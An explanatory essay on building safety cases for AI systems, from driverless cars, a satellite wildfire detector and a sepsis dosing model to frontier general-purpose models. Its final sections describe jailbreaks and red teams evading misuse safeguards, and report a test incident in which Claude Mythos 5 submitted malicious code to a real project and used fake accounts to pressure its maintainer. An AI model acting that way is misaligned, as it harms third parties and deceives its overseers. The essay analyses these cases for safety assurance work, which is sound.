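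Even with the right participants, reflective equilibrium may not settle a real disagreement. It provides a way to deliberate and a test for when to stop, but the participants may never meet that test. The top claim also sets a different standard from JG5, at the bottom of the argument. The top claim requires that no one could *reasonably* reject the system, while JG5 requires that the participants *actually* agree. One stubborn participant can block agreement without a good reason, and tired participants can agree to something they could reasonably have rejected.

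Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful parties could dominate the discussion. Rawls asked people to imagine that they did not know their own place in society, but Porter and colleagues doubt that people in a real meeting could do this. They recommend good representation for the most vulnerable and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep everyone to the shared aim. These measures should help with bullying, but they help less when two fair-minded people weigh things differently. Kaas and colleagues concede that no common scale exists for comparing, say, a patient's health with a clinician's professional skill.

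Townsend and colleagues are more candid about this, saying that people may have to live with some deep moral conflicts. Where a conflict can't be resolved, they advise identifying it and setting a policy for how to proceed. In a safety case, that would mean recording the objection, who overruled it and why. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) explore another approach in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*. This could work for the curtains, because the robot can ask the user about them on a calm day. It is less helpful with the plumber, who may leave before anyone can ask him.

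Another answer is to give the people affected more control over the argument itself. Habli and colleagues point to a bottom-up alternative by Burr and Leslie, in which stakeholders help to design the structure of the argument. In PRAISE, Porter and colleagues set the structure first and invite stakeholders to fill it in, though stakeholders may also revise it. People who receive care at home might well begin with loneliness or dignity instead of four principles from medical ethics. But every case could then have a different structure, which would make cases harder to compare and review.

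Other recent methods raise the same question of who gets a say. *E-LENS* (2025) builds an ethics assurance case from users' requirements and keeps a traceable link between the two. This gives developers a clear place to start, but a team that relied on users alone could miss visitors such as the plumber. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (2026) translates principles into requirements for drones that carry out triage. Nobody can consult the casualties in advance, so someone has to represent them.

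Harms to whole populations are harder still. Porter and colleagues ask how far the matrices should reach, from people who mine minerals for computer chips to future generations. They warn that narrowing the scope to keep the work manageable can become "wilful myopia". The Dora team left out environmental damage for reasons of scope.

The justice module also works by comparing groups, so it does little to address a danger that everyone shares. Suppose a system saves every person in the country an hour a day and exposes them all to the same small chance of a catastrophe. The system passes the first check in JG3 because no group bears only risk, and it passes JG4 because nobody falls behind anybody else. The participants in JG5 might still refuse, but they would be deciding for millions of people who never took part. The ethics argument then depends almost entirely on whether the risk is tolerable,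 and PRAISE does not specify a threshold for that.

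## Deriving safety requirements for the system and its purpose-trained models

The system argument doesn't set a threshold for tolerable risk either. York's method for this module, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), starts from a definition of "sufficiently safe" that somebody else has already agreed. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, use driverless cars to show how hard it is to agree on that definition. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether these cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority. A team that uses the BIG argument therefore has to set the threshold itself, ideally before it knows how well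 its system performs.

With a threshold in place, the team can trace each possible harm down to the data used to train a model. SACE covers the steps from harms to requirements for parts of the system, and AMLAS, York's method for machine-learning models, covers the rest. York first issued SACE in 2022. The July 2026 version mainly revises the verification stage, so the method that Habli and colleagues built into the BIG argument is largely unchanged.

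### Inside and outside the operating context

The top claim of the system argument, G0, is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it. G1 covers operation in the context the designers planned for, and G7 covers operation outside that context.

To define the context, the team writes down what the system may do on its own, what conditions and objects it may meet, and what sequences of events it has to handle. The team must judge how much detail to include. If the description for an office robot lists "walls" but leaves out their material, the team may not notice that the robot's laser scanner can't detect glass walls. The description for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults. But each new distinction multiplies the combinations the team has to analyse.

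The way people work is part of the context too, and the official procedure may describe it badly. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a study of intravenous infusions in intensive care. The researchers used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, a way of mapping how a job varies in practice. Under the standard procedure, nurses needed a written prescription before giving a drug. But in an emergency, or when the doctor was too busy to write one, a nurse might give the drug on the doctor's verbal instruction, and the doctor would issue the prescription later.

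An engineer who had read only the procedure could easily design an AI infusion system that won't start without an electronic prescription. The system would follow the rules but could delay an urgent drug. The team can use the study to decide which risks to investigate, though the study describes practice before automation and so doesn't prove that such a system would harm anyone. The team might add an emergency override, but it would then have to argue that staff can use the override quickly enough and won't end up using it for every patient.

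Systems also leave their planned context. A self-driving car may run into a flash flood, or a farm robot that is safe in rain but not in snow may be working when rain turns to sleet. To support G7, the team has to show that the system recognises the boundary of that context in time and then takes the least risky action. Sensors are imprecise, so the system needs a margin. A drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of 20 km/h, might treat 12 km/h as its limit.

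The safest response depends on the system. A satellite in trouble can turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the ground and wait for commands. A car has passengers on board and traffic behind it, and handing control to the driver only works if the driver has time to take over.

### From hazards to requirements

The team derives safety requirements from hazardous scenarios within the planned context. Each scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. For example, an office robot is following its planned path, an object is in the way, and the robot continues at the same speed.

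To find these scenarios, the team checks every point where the system chooses between actions and compares what is there with what the system has detected. The robot may hit the object because it failed to detect it, or it may detect the object and drive on anyway. False detections can also be dangerous. If a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, the driver behind may run into it.

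The argument depends on the quality of the list of scenarios, so York's template puts an assurance claim point there. Hawkins and colleagues accept in the SACE guidance that nobody can specify every scenario on a city street. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of the system and its environment in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*. These models would let a team argue more rigorously that its requirements are complete, though they still expect some uncertainty because the systems and their surroundings are so complex.

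Next, the team writes the safe operating concept, a set of requirements and restrictions that should deal with all the hazardous scenarios. The requirements describe the behaviour of the whole system. For instance, they may require a car to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to react to sudden braking, but they do not specify the car's own brakes. The restrictions may apply only after a failure. A passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors could still take people to a safe place at low speed.

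Engineers then refine the requirements tier by tier as they decide on the design. The requirement for the car's following distance might become a limit on how far the sensors can misjudge the gap, a rule for the software that chooses the speed, and a minimum stopping force for the brakes. At every tier, the team must justify that the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones. Even if all three parts meet their requirements, the car could still hit the vehicle in front, for example because nobody allowed for the delay as data passes between them.

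Each design choice can also create hazards. Engineers might choose cameras for a shuttle and then find that the cameras work poorly in strong, low sun, so the shuttle could drive too close to the footpath. The engineers can add a different kind of sensor or restrict when the shuttle runs, but then they have to analyse the new design. Such problems cost more to fix later in a project. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts the ideas in SACE to railway systems that are still concepts, so that developers can judge whether a system is feasible before they spend much on it.

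### How the architecture can ease demands on a model

A good design can reduce what the team has to prove about an AI model. In the drone example, the monitor on the AI stabiliser blocks sudden large commands, which could strain the drone or send it off course near a building. In a related design that Habli and colleagues describe, a monitor measures the AI's performance and switches to a conventional controller if it falls below a threshold. That controller may adapt less well to the conditions, but engineers know how to assure it.

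As an invented example, suppose the AI stabiliser sends a dangerous command once in 10,000 flying hours, and the monitor fails to stop one in 100 of these commands. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command reaches the propellers once in a million hours. Without the monitor, the stabiliser would have to be that reliable, and to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the team would need about three million flying hours without a dangerous command. With the monitor, the team needs about 30,000 such hours for the stabiliser, plus evidence about the monitor, which is much simpler software.

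The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues say that a monitor should be independent of the component it checks but may use the same inputs. If the drone's motion sensor fails, the stabiliser may send a wrong command and the monitor may pass it, because both use the same false reading. Identical backups have a similar weakness because they share the same flaws.

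*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the extra evidence comes from consecutive camera frames. A pedestrian detector is right in 80% of frames, and the car goes by the majority over several frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, a majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. The real figure will be lower because errors tend to repeat across frames. For example, a child half hidden behind a parked van is half hidden in all five. The team therefore has to measure the figure on video instead of calculating it from single images.

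A monitor also needs a criterion to check outputs against. A limit on how fast a propeller command may change is easy to set, but an image classifier is much harder to monitor in use because the system has no correct answer to compare with the classifier's. For a component like this, the team has to rely more on evidence about the model itself.

### Four requirements for a wildfire detector

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) works through such a case in detail. In the design, eight small satellites orbit at a height of 450 km. A neural network on each satellite looks for fires in the images and sends a short text alert to a ground station, which passes it to the emergency services. A satellite could send 30 alerts of 5 kilobytes each in 0.12 seconds, whereas sending 30 images of about 20 megabytes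 each would take the whole eight minutes it is in contact with the ground station.

The team identified two hazards. The emergency services may miss a fire, or they may go to a fire that doesn't exist and be unavailable for a real one. It set four requirements for the service to control these hazards:

| Requirement | What the team needs to justify the number |
|---|---|
| Locate an active fire within 200 m of its true position | Evidence that crews sent to the reported position can find and reach the fire |
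| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | Data on how far fires spread in that time, and an analysis of how often the satellites pass |
| Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellites' instruments capture | An account of which fires make up the other 5%, and who else would spot them |
| Raise no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month | Evidence that crews can cope with 52, and that both counts cover the same area |

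The right-hand column is a suggestion. Hawkins and colleagues derived the requirements in a separate safety assessment that is not part of the published case. The argument explicitly assumes that the assessment got the requirements right. The published case can therefore show that the network meets its targets, but readers have to look elsewhere for reasons to accept them.

The existing service, FIRMS, gives some idea of how demanding the requirements are. It locates fires to within 375 m or 1 km, depending on the instrument, and takes three hours to report a fire after a satellite observes it. Its satellites may not return for two days, so in the worst case a report arrives about 51 hours after the fire becomes visible. The new service must report a fire within three hours of its start. The neural network can do little to shorten the delay, which depends mostly on how often satellites pass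 and on the communication links, so the team left the three-hour requirement to other parts of the system and gave the network a share of the other three requirements.

The 95% requirement allows the service to miss one in 20 of the fires that the satellites capture. The United States averaged 69,000 wildfires a year in 2020 and 2021. If the satellites captured all of them, the service could miss 3,450 a year and still meet the requirement. A fire that the instruments never capture, perhaps because it starts and spreads between two passes, doesn't count as a miss.

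The percentage also gives every fire equal weight. A network could find all the large fires and miss mainly small, recent ones, although early detection is the main purpose of the service. More passes may not solve this, because a small fire under thick smoke may escape detection on the next pass for the same reason, and by then the three hours may be over. If misses were independent, two in a row would happen only once in 400 fires. A better requirement would set detection rates for different sizes of fire and the pass by which the network must find them.

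The team can't set the requirements for detecting fires and limiting false alerts separately. Networks of this kind typically give each image a score, and the team chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more fires but also raises more false alerts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the satellites take 100,000 images a month and 200 of them each show a different fire. At 95% detection, the network finds 190 fires. To stay within 52 false alerts, it can wrongly flag only about one in 1,900 of the images without a fire. If the team lowered the threshold to find 196 fires, false alerts might rise to 400, which would be two thirds of all alerts. Crews might then start to assume that alerts are probably false and respond slowly to real fires, so too many false alerts can also lead to the first hazard. A network that never raised an alert would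 classify 99.8% of the images correctly but miss every fire.

The location requirement also affects both hazards. If an alert gives a location two kilometres from the fire, the crew goes to a place with no fire while the real one burns.

The limit of 52 false alerts is the easiest of the four numbers to defend, since the AMLAS guidance allows an existing system's performance to be used as one source of criteria for acceptable risk. However, matching FIRMS shows only that the new service is no worse. The comparison may also be uneven, because a service that looks at the same forest more often has more chances to raise a false alert, and so needs a lower error rate per image to meet the same monthly limit. Even 52 might be too many if the emergency services began to send crews automatically to every alert.

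### From requirements to training data

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, begins with the requirements that the system team has given to the model. It has six stages:

1. *Scoping.* The team records which system requirements the model must help to meet, and in what setting.
2. *Safety requirements.* It translates them into properties of the model that it can measure.
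3. *Data management.* It specifies, collects and checks the data.
4. *Model learning.* It trains several candidate models, chooses one and records why.
5. *Verification.* People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. *Deployment.* The team installs the model in the system and checks that the system still meets its requirements.

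The stages are iterative, so a failure in verification may send the team back to collect more data or reconsider the requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a model in a car's emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence resulting from the process. Hawkins and colleagues describe the wildfire case as the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component, although the SMIRK case appeared in April 2022, five months before they submitted theirs to a journal. AMLAS works best when the team controls the training data, which it rarely does with a general-purpose model from another company.

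Much of a requirement's original meaning can disappear in the second stage. The AMLAS guidance starts from a requirement that a car identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 m away. This becomes a requirement that the model's box around a person be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. A developer can measure that, but someone still has to argue that boxes this accurate let the car stop in time. In the wildfire case, 200 m corresponds to 20 pixels at the instrument's best resolution. If errors in the satellite's position and pointing could account for 100 m, only 10 pixels are left for the network's errors.

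Hawkins and colleagues require both performance and robustness. Performance is how well the model does on a measure such as the share of pedestrians it finds. Robustness is how well it maintains that performance when inputs differ from the training data, for example in poor light. They warn against relying on a single measure, because some mistakes matter more than others. For example, a car that misreads a 40 mph sign is more likely to kill someone if it reads 70 than if it reads 30.

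The third stage makes four demands on the data.

*Relevance* means the data match the setting in which the model will work. A model for X-rays in British hospitals needs images from the types of machine those hospitals use. The wildfire team trained its network on images from the existing Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 satellite programmes, so it designed its own satellites with similar instruments and orbits.

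*Completeness* means that the data cover the range of conditions the model will meet. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a model that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. Seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A check might reveal that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Few teams can fill every gap, but they can identify them and explain why any that remain are tolerable.

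*Accuracy* applies to labels as well as measurements. In one study of eye disease, researchers first labelled each image with the majority view of three specialists. When they instead used labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication, the model's errors fell by 30%.

*Balance* concerns how many examples of each kind the data contain. DeepMind trained a model to predict acute kidney failure on data in which 93.6% of the patients were men, so its overall results are weak evidence of how well it works for women. Checking sex or ethnicity separately can miss a rare combination of characteristics. Habli and colleagues describe a method that scores how common each example is, since models tend to make more mistakes on unusual ones. Developers can look for what the unusual examples share and collect more of them.

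These demands can conflict. Fires are rare, so a team may train its network on a set in which half the images show a fire. That may help the network learn, but the team can't use such a set to estimate false alerts per month without correcting for how rare fires really are.

The team needs separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification. The people gathering the verification data should try to break the model. They might look for scenes that combine fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road, which ordinary driving footage is unlikely to contain. The developers must not see these examples, because they could then train a model that handles those images but still fails on similar ones.

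### The sepsis experiment

AMLAS mainly concerns supervised learning, in which the training data come with the right answers. Habli and colleagues apply it to reinforcement learning, using the sepsis model from the discussion of integration. The hazard is a sudden change in the dose of vasopressor. The patient's blood pressure may collapse if the dose falls too fast, and a rapid increase may cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

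The researchers counted a change between consecutive doses as large if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. They compared the doses clinicians had given with those the model would have recommended for the same patients, and sorted 2,160 cases by the largest change in each. They then altered the model, retrained it and repeated the comparison.

| Who chose the dose | Largest change up to 0.75 | Largest change above 0.75 | Share above 0.75 |
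|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2,100 | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 1,404 | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 1,990 | 170 | 8% |

One alteration was to the information the model receives. The researchers removed the time step from its 48 inputs and added the relative change in dose. The other was to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

*L* = E[(*Q*ₜ − *Q*)²] + *λ*₁ max(|*Q*| − *Q*ₗ, 0) + *λ*₂ max(|*V*| − 0.75, 0)

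Here *Q* is the model's estimate of the long-term value of giving a certain dose to a patient in a certain state, *Q*ₜ is the target for that estimate, and E is an average. The middle term discourages estimates beyond a limit, *Q*ₗ. The original model had the first two terms, and the researchers added the last one, in which *V* is the recommended dose minus the previous dose.

The new term adds nothing for a change of up to 0.75 in either direction. Beyond that, the penalty grows with the size of the change, from 0.25*λ*₂ for a change of 1.0 to 1.25*λ*₂ for a change of 2.0. The researchers choose *λ*₂. If it is too small, the penalty may have little effect, and if it is too large, the model may avoid big changes even for patients who need them.

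The number of cases with a large change fell by more than three quarters but was still nearly three times the clinicians' figure. Because the researchers changed the inputs and the loss function together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The penalty also discourages large changes without preventing them. A monitor outside the model could block them all, but clinicians made a large change in 60 cases and presumably had reasons for at least some of them.

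Habli and colleagues point out that the modified model is much closer to clinicians' behaviour. This is reassuring about one hazard, but it doesn't establish that patients would do better. The patients received the doses their clinicians chose, so nobody observed what the model's doses would have done. A model that copied clinicians exactly would make large dose changes in 3% of cases but wouldn't improve treatment, which is the reason for using reinforcement learning. A model could also make large changes in 3% of cases and choose the wrong patients every time, or reach a dangerous dose through a series of small steps, each below the threshold.

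The experiment supports only the claim that engineers can trace a clinical hazard to a specific change in training and measure its effect on the model's recommendations. A claim about patient outcomes needs clinical evidence. The AMLAS guidance describes a six-month hospital trial of an eye-disease system, in which clinicians make the decisions and can overrule the system. A similar trial for sepsis would be slower and riskier than running the model on old records, but it could measure patient outcomes.

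### Why headline accuracy misleads

The researchers found the large dose changes because they looked for a particular hazard. Verification of image classifiers also needs to look for particular hazards, because a single accuracy figure can leave out the conditions in which they fail. The haze tests that Habli and colleagues describe used six neural networks and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Four networks classified between 47% and 53% of the images correctly. The other two, both convolutional networks, reached 84.07% and 85.17%, so a developer going by these figures would choose the network with 85.17%.

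The researchers then added haze to the images, reduced their contrast or blurred them. They varied the strength of each effect from 0 to 1 and recorded the level at which each network began to get an image wrong. The networks got worse at different rates, and the best-performing network changed as the haze thickened.

Haze is a more useful test than the small changes to individual pixels that researchers often study. Hawkins and colleagues note that a proof may guarantee that a network's answer for one image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06. An engineer can't tell from this whether the network will work in the rain. Artificial haze has a milder form of the same problem, because the team still has to work out what visibility a haze strength of 0.4 corresponds to on a real road, and check that real fog affects the network in the same way.

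Habli and colleagues suggest improving the model for the conditions in which it performs badly, or installing several models and switching between them. Switching adds work at the system level, because the system then needs a way to measure haze, a requirement for how accurately and quickly it does so, and an argument about what happens if it picks the wrong model.

A well-tested model may still fail once it is part of a system, because its developers made assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings. If they tested a pedestrian detector only in daylight, the car has to measure the light and give control back to the driver before it gets too dark. Simulators can help check such arrangements, but they often represent sensor noise poorly. The wildfire project got as far as a demonstration system, which the team tested in a mission simulator with the intended hardware, according to the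 University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*. Under the design, people on the ground also check the network during operation by comparing its alerts with records from other fire-detection services, and they update the software if the network does not perform well enough.

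## Arguing that a frontier general-purpose model is safe enough

AMLAS begins with safety requirements that come from the system the model will be used in. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such requirements, because nobody has yet decided what that system will be. York's General-Purpose AI Model Safety Argument starts instead from the model's capabilities, meaning which tasks it can perform and how well.

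### The claims in the module

The top claim, GPG1, is that the capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". For each capability, the team must argue either that it is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome or that one or more controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues mention two kinds of control: trustworthy behaviour, where the model could do harm but reliably doesn't, and oversight by credible AI advisers.

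The team also has to define its terms in context boxes. GPC3 defines "unacceptable outcomes" and GPC5 defines "credible AI advisors". Without GPC3, two readers could both accept GPG1 even if one took "unacceptable outcomes" to mean a pandemic and the other an insulting email.

The pattern adapts a proposal by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Cases*. They were concerned with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, and described four "building block" arguments. They expected developers to rely on arguments further down the list as models became more powerful.

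| Building block | What the developer argues | Place in York's module |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even unmonitored | First option for each capability |
| Control | The model could not cause one given the measures around it | Second option |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but consistently behaves as intended | A control built into the model |
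| Deference | Credible AI advisers say that the model is safe | An external control |

York's version of the fourth block is confusing. Clymer and colleagues treat an AI adviser's verdict as evidence. If the adviser can block a dangerous output, it is a control and belongs where York puts it. If it only gives an opinion, it reduces no risk, and the team should cite the opinion in support of some other claim. A careful team would say in GPC5 which kind of adviser it means.

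Requiring definitions is not entirely new. In the second of the six steps in Clymer and colleagues' method, developers must replace "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the server. York shows the definitions in the diagram and lets the team include harms well short of a catastrophe. However, York's module has no counterpart to the sixth step, in which developers look for harm that arises when parts of the system interact.

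### Help with a biological attack

Suppose a developer fills in the module for a model's capability to help someone make a biological weapon. Habli and colleagues quote wording from Google DeepMind about a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. The developer would have to define "significantly", "non-expert" and "known" before testing anything.

It would then try the inability argument, as set out by Clymer and colleagues. A red team lists the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm and designs proxy tasks, safer tasks that anyone following those routes would need to be able to do. The developer trains the model on the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails them. The developer must also argue that the red team is about as good at finding routes as real attackers would be, which is difficult because attackers can combine the model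 with software the red team never thought of.

This kind of argument was enough for a while. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, once held that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, so capability tests sufficed. By late 2026, that was no longer true of biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, it found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

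Part of the inability argument still holds for biology. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A developer in this position can use York's first option for novel weapons but needs the second for known ones, so it should enter the two capabilities separately.

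The tests behind such judgments are proxies. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it works through a simulated laboratory procedure to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms. If a model failed such tasks after serious efforts to train it, the developer would have some evidence that the model couldn't do them. Success is harder to interpret because a simulation leaves out practical problems such as spilled samples and contaminated cultures.

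The evidence in the BIG paper concerns the trustworthy behaviour branch and is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering its biological and cyber capabilities, its ability to develop software and AI, and its safeguards. The American results showed that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safeguards, could make the model assist with potentially harmful requests. Habli and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards are only one of several controls a case needs. That is sensible, but the example provides evidence against one branch of the argument and does not show how a developer would complete the others.

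A more recent test separates the branches better. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biosecurity group's tests of several versions of the model that shared a checkpoint but had different safeguards. The group asked for help evading screening, such as the checks that suppliers of synthetic DNA make on orders. Every version with full safeguards refused. An early version without the external biological classifiers, which are programs that check for dangerous content, rarely refused. The refusals therefore came mostly from the classifiers, and a claim that this early version behaved in a trustworthy way would have been false.

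SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark. This is encouraging, but as with verification data in AMLAS, a perfect score is weaker evidence about other requests once the developer knows which test the model failed.

**External controls.** Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Restricting access is a control, so the case for Mythos depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic used classifiers that detected cyber requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This kind of control lets a developer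 rely on the older model's limits in its safety case, but the developer still has to show that the older model is safe enough.

Controls also have drawbacks, which York's ethics module is supposed to weigh. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests because it was stopping too much legitimate work. The model still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. After the change, a safety case written in July would have had an outdated description of the safeguards, and the developer would have had to test the new ones.

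### How much do the safeguards reduce the risk?

York's second option is to argue that controls reduce the risk, without specifying by how much. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), shows how a developer could estimate the reduction. The hypothetical developer has already found that its assistant could help with a serious attack, so it can't argue that the assistant lacks the ability. It argues instead that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

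The case has three main claims below the top one. C1 is that the assistant can push risk above the threshold in only one way, by helping novices follow a particular route to harm. C2 is that the risk stays below the threshold if the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. C3 is that the safeguards will remain in place.

The safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, bans and cash rewards for reporting jailbreaks. To test them, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long each person spends evading the safeguards. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks, and the developer adds the time an attacker would lose to bans.

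An "uplift model" turns those times into an estimate of harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after *t* days and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. Then the yearly risk is:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. Someone who makes *r* requests, at *Q* a day, spends *r*/*Q* days using the assistant and another *E*(*r*) days evading its safeguards. Their chance of success is the same as it would have been after *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected assistant:

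*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

(The published formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one. This must be a slip, because the safeguards could then never produce a positive uplift.)

In this invented example, ten people a year each spend 90 days on an attempt, and each success does £1 billion of damage. In the third row, they each spend 60 of the 90 days evading safeguards, which leaves 30 days of useful help.

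| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | £10 million | None |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | £200 million | £190 million |
| Safeguards that take 60 days to evade | 0.3% | £30 million | £20 million |
| Published jailbreak that takes a day to learn | Almost 2% | Almost £200 million | Almost £190 million |

If the threshold were £25 million, the safeguards in the third row would be good enough. But nobody has a reliable count of such attempts, and if there were 20 a year instead of ten, the uplift would double to £40 million and the same safeguards would no longer be good enough.

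The last row is why the developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example settings, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to pass the threshold after a jailbreak defeated all the safeguards, because attackers still needed time to carry out their attacks. The developer would therefore have time to improve the safeguards or, at worst, restrict access.

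This reasoning suits biology better than cyberattacks. An attacker using a model that can write a working exploit could do damage within days of a jailbreak, long before the month was up. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to make for fast harms, harms that need only a few requests, and categories with many routes to harm. They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Expert assessment is the case's only evidence for those parameters and for the claim that the harmful requests are representative.

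More recent models also put C1 in doubt. The case defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and requires a red team that is on average more capable than such novices. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". A developer with such a model would need another branch of the argument for those actors, with a much stronger red team. The developer would also have far less data on how many such actors there are and how long they would keep trying.

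### What developers publish

Habli and colleagues were encouraged that frontier companies had begun to publish preliminary safety cases. They singled out Anthropic, which used safety cases to support its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The company substantially changed the policy on 24 February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has a long section on Risk Reports, including their external review, and an appendix with notes on the old safety levels.

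A Risk Report can contain much of what a safety case needs, but it can describe how large the risk appears to be without defending a claim that the system is safe enough. Clymer and colleagues recommended in 2024 that regulators read "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. An honest Risk Report could supply material for both.

The version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework that the BIG paper describes uses "critical capability levels" and discusses safety cases as a possible way to show that a developer has reduced the risk enough. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

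Most of the detailed evidence appears in system cards, the reports that companies publish with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is arranged by subject, with sections on capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards. A reviewer using York's module would have to work out which test supports which claim, and would probably find some claims untested and some tests unrelated to any claim.

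### Can a model cause harm on its own?

Habli and colleagues claim in a footnote that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. The claim assumes that a person has to supply hostile intent and resources. A test in July 2026 makes it harder to accept as a general rule.

The UK AI Security Institute described the test in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, this did no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

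On one reading, the model supplied the harmful intent that, according to the footnote, would come from a person. The institute was running a test and meant the maintainer no harm, so checking the identity of users would not have helped. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often.

The other reading is that the tools and access belonged to the system. In a chat window with no internet connection, the same model could have written the code but not submitted it. The institute had also removed a safeguard that ordinary customers would have had. On this view, the footnote is correct, and the incident shows why a case needs a system module.

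The second reading is right about where engineers could have stopped the attack, but the first matters more to anyone writing the safety case. Companies now routinely give models internet access and accounts, because an agent can do little without them, so access to resources is not much of an obstacle any more. If the model can also choose a harmful course of action without a hostile user, an ordinary product can meet both of the footnote's conditions. The footnote is still literally true, but a developer can't use it as a reason to leave the model's own behaviour to the system team.

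Habli and colleagues seem to accept this in their conclusion. They write that some capabilities, such as undermining oversight, are concerning in any context, and that developers should ensure "with high confidence" that models do not exhibit them.

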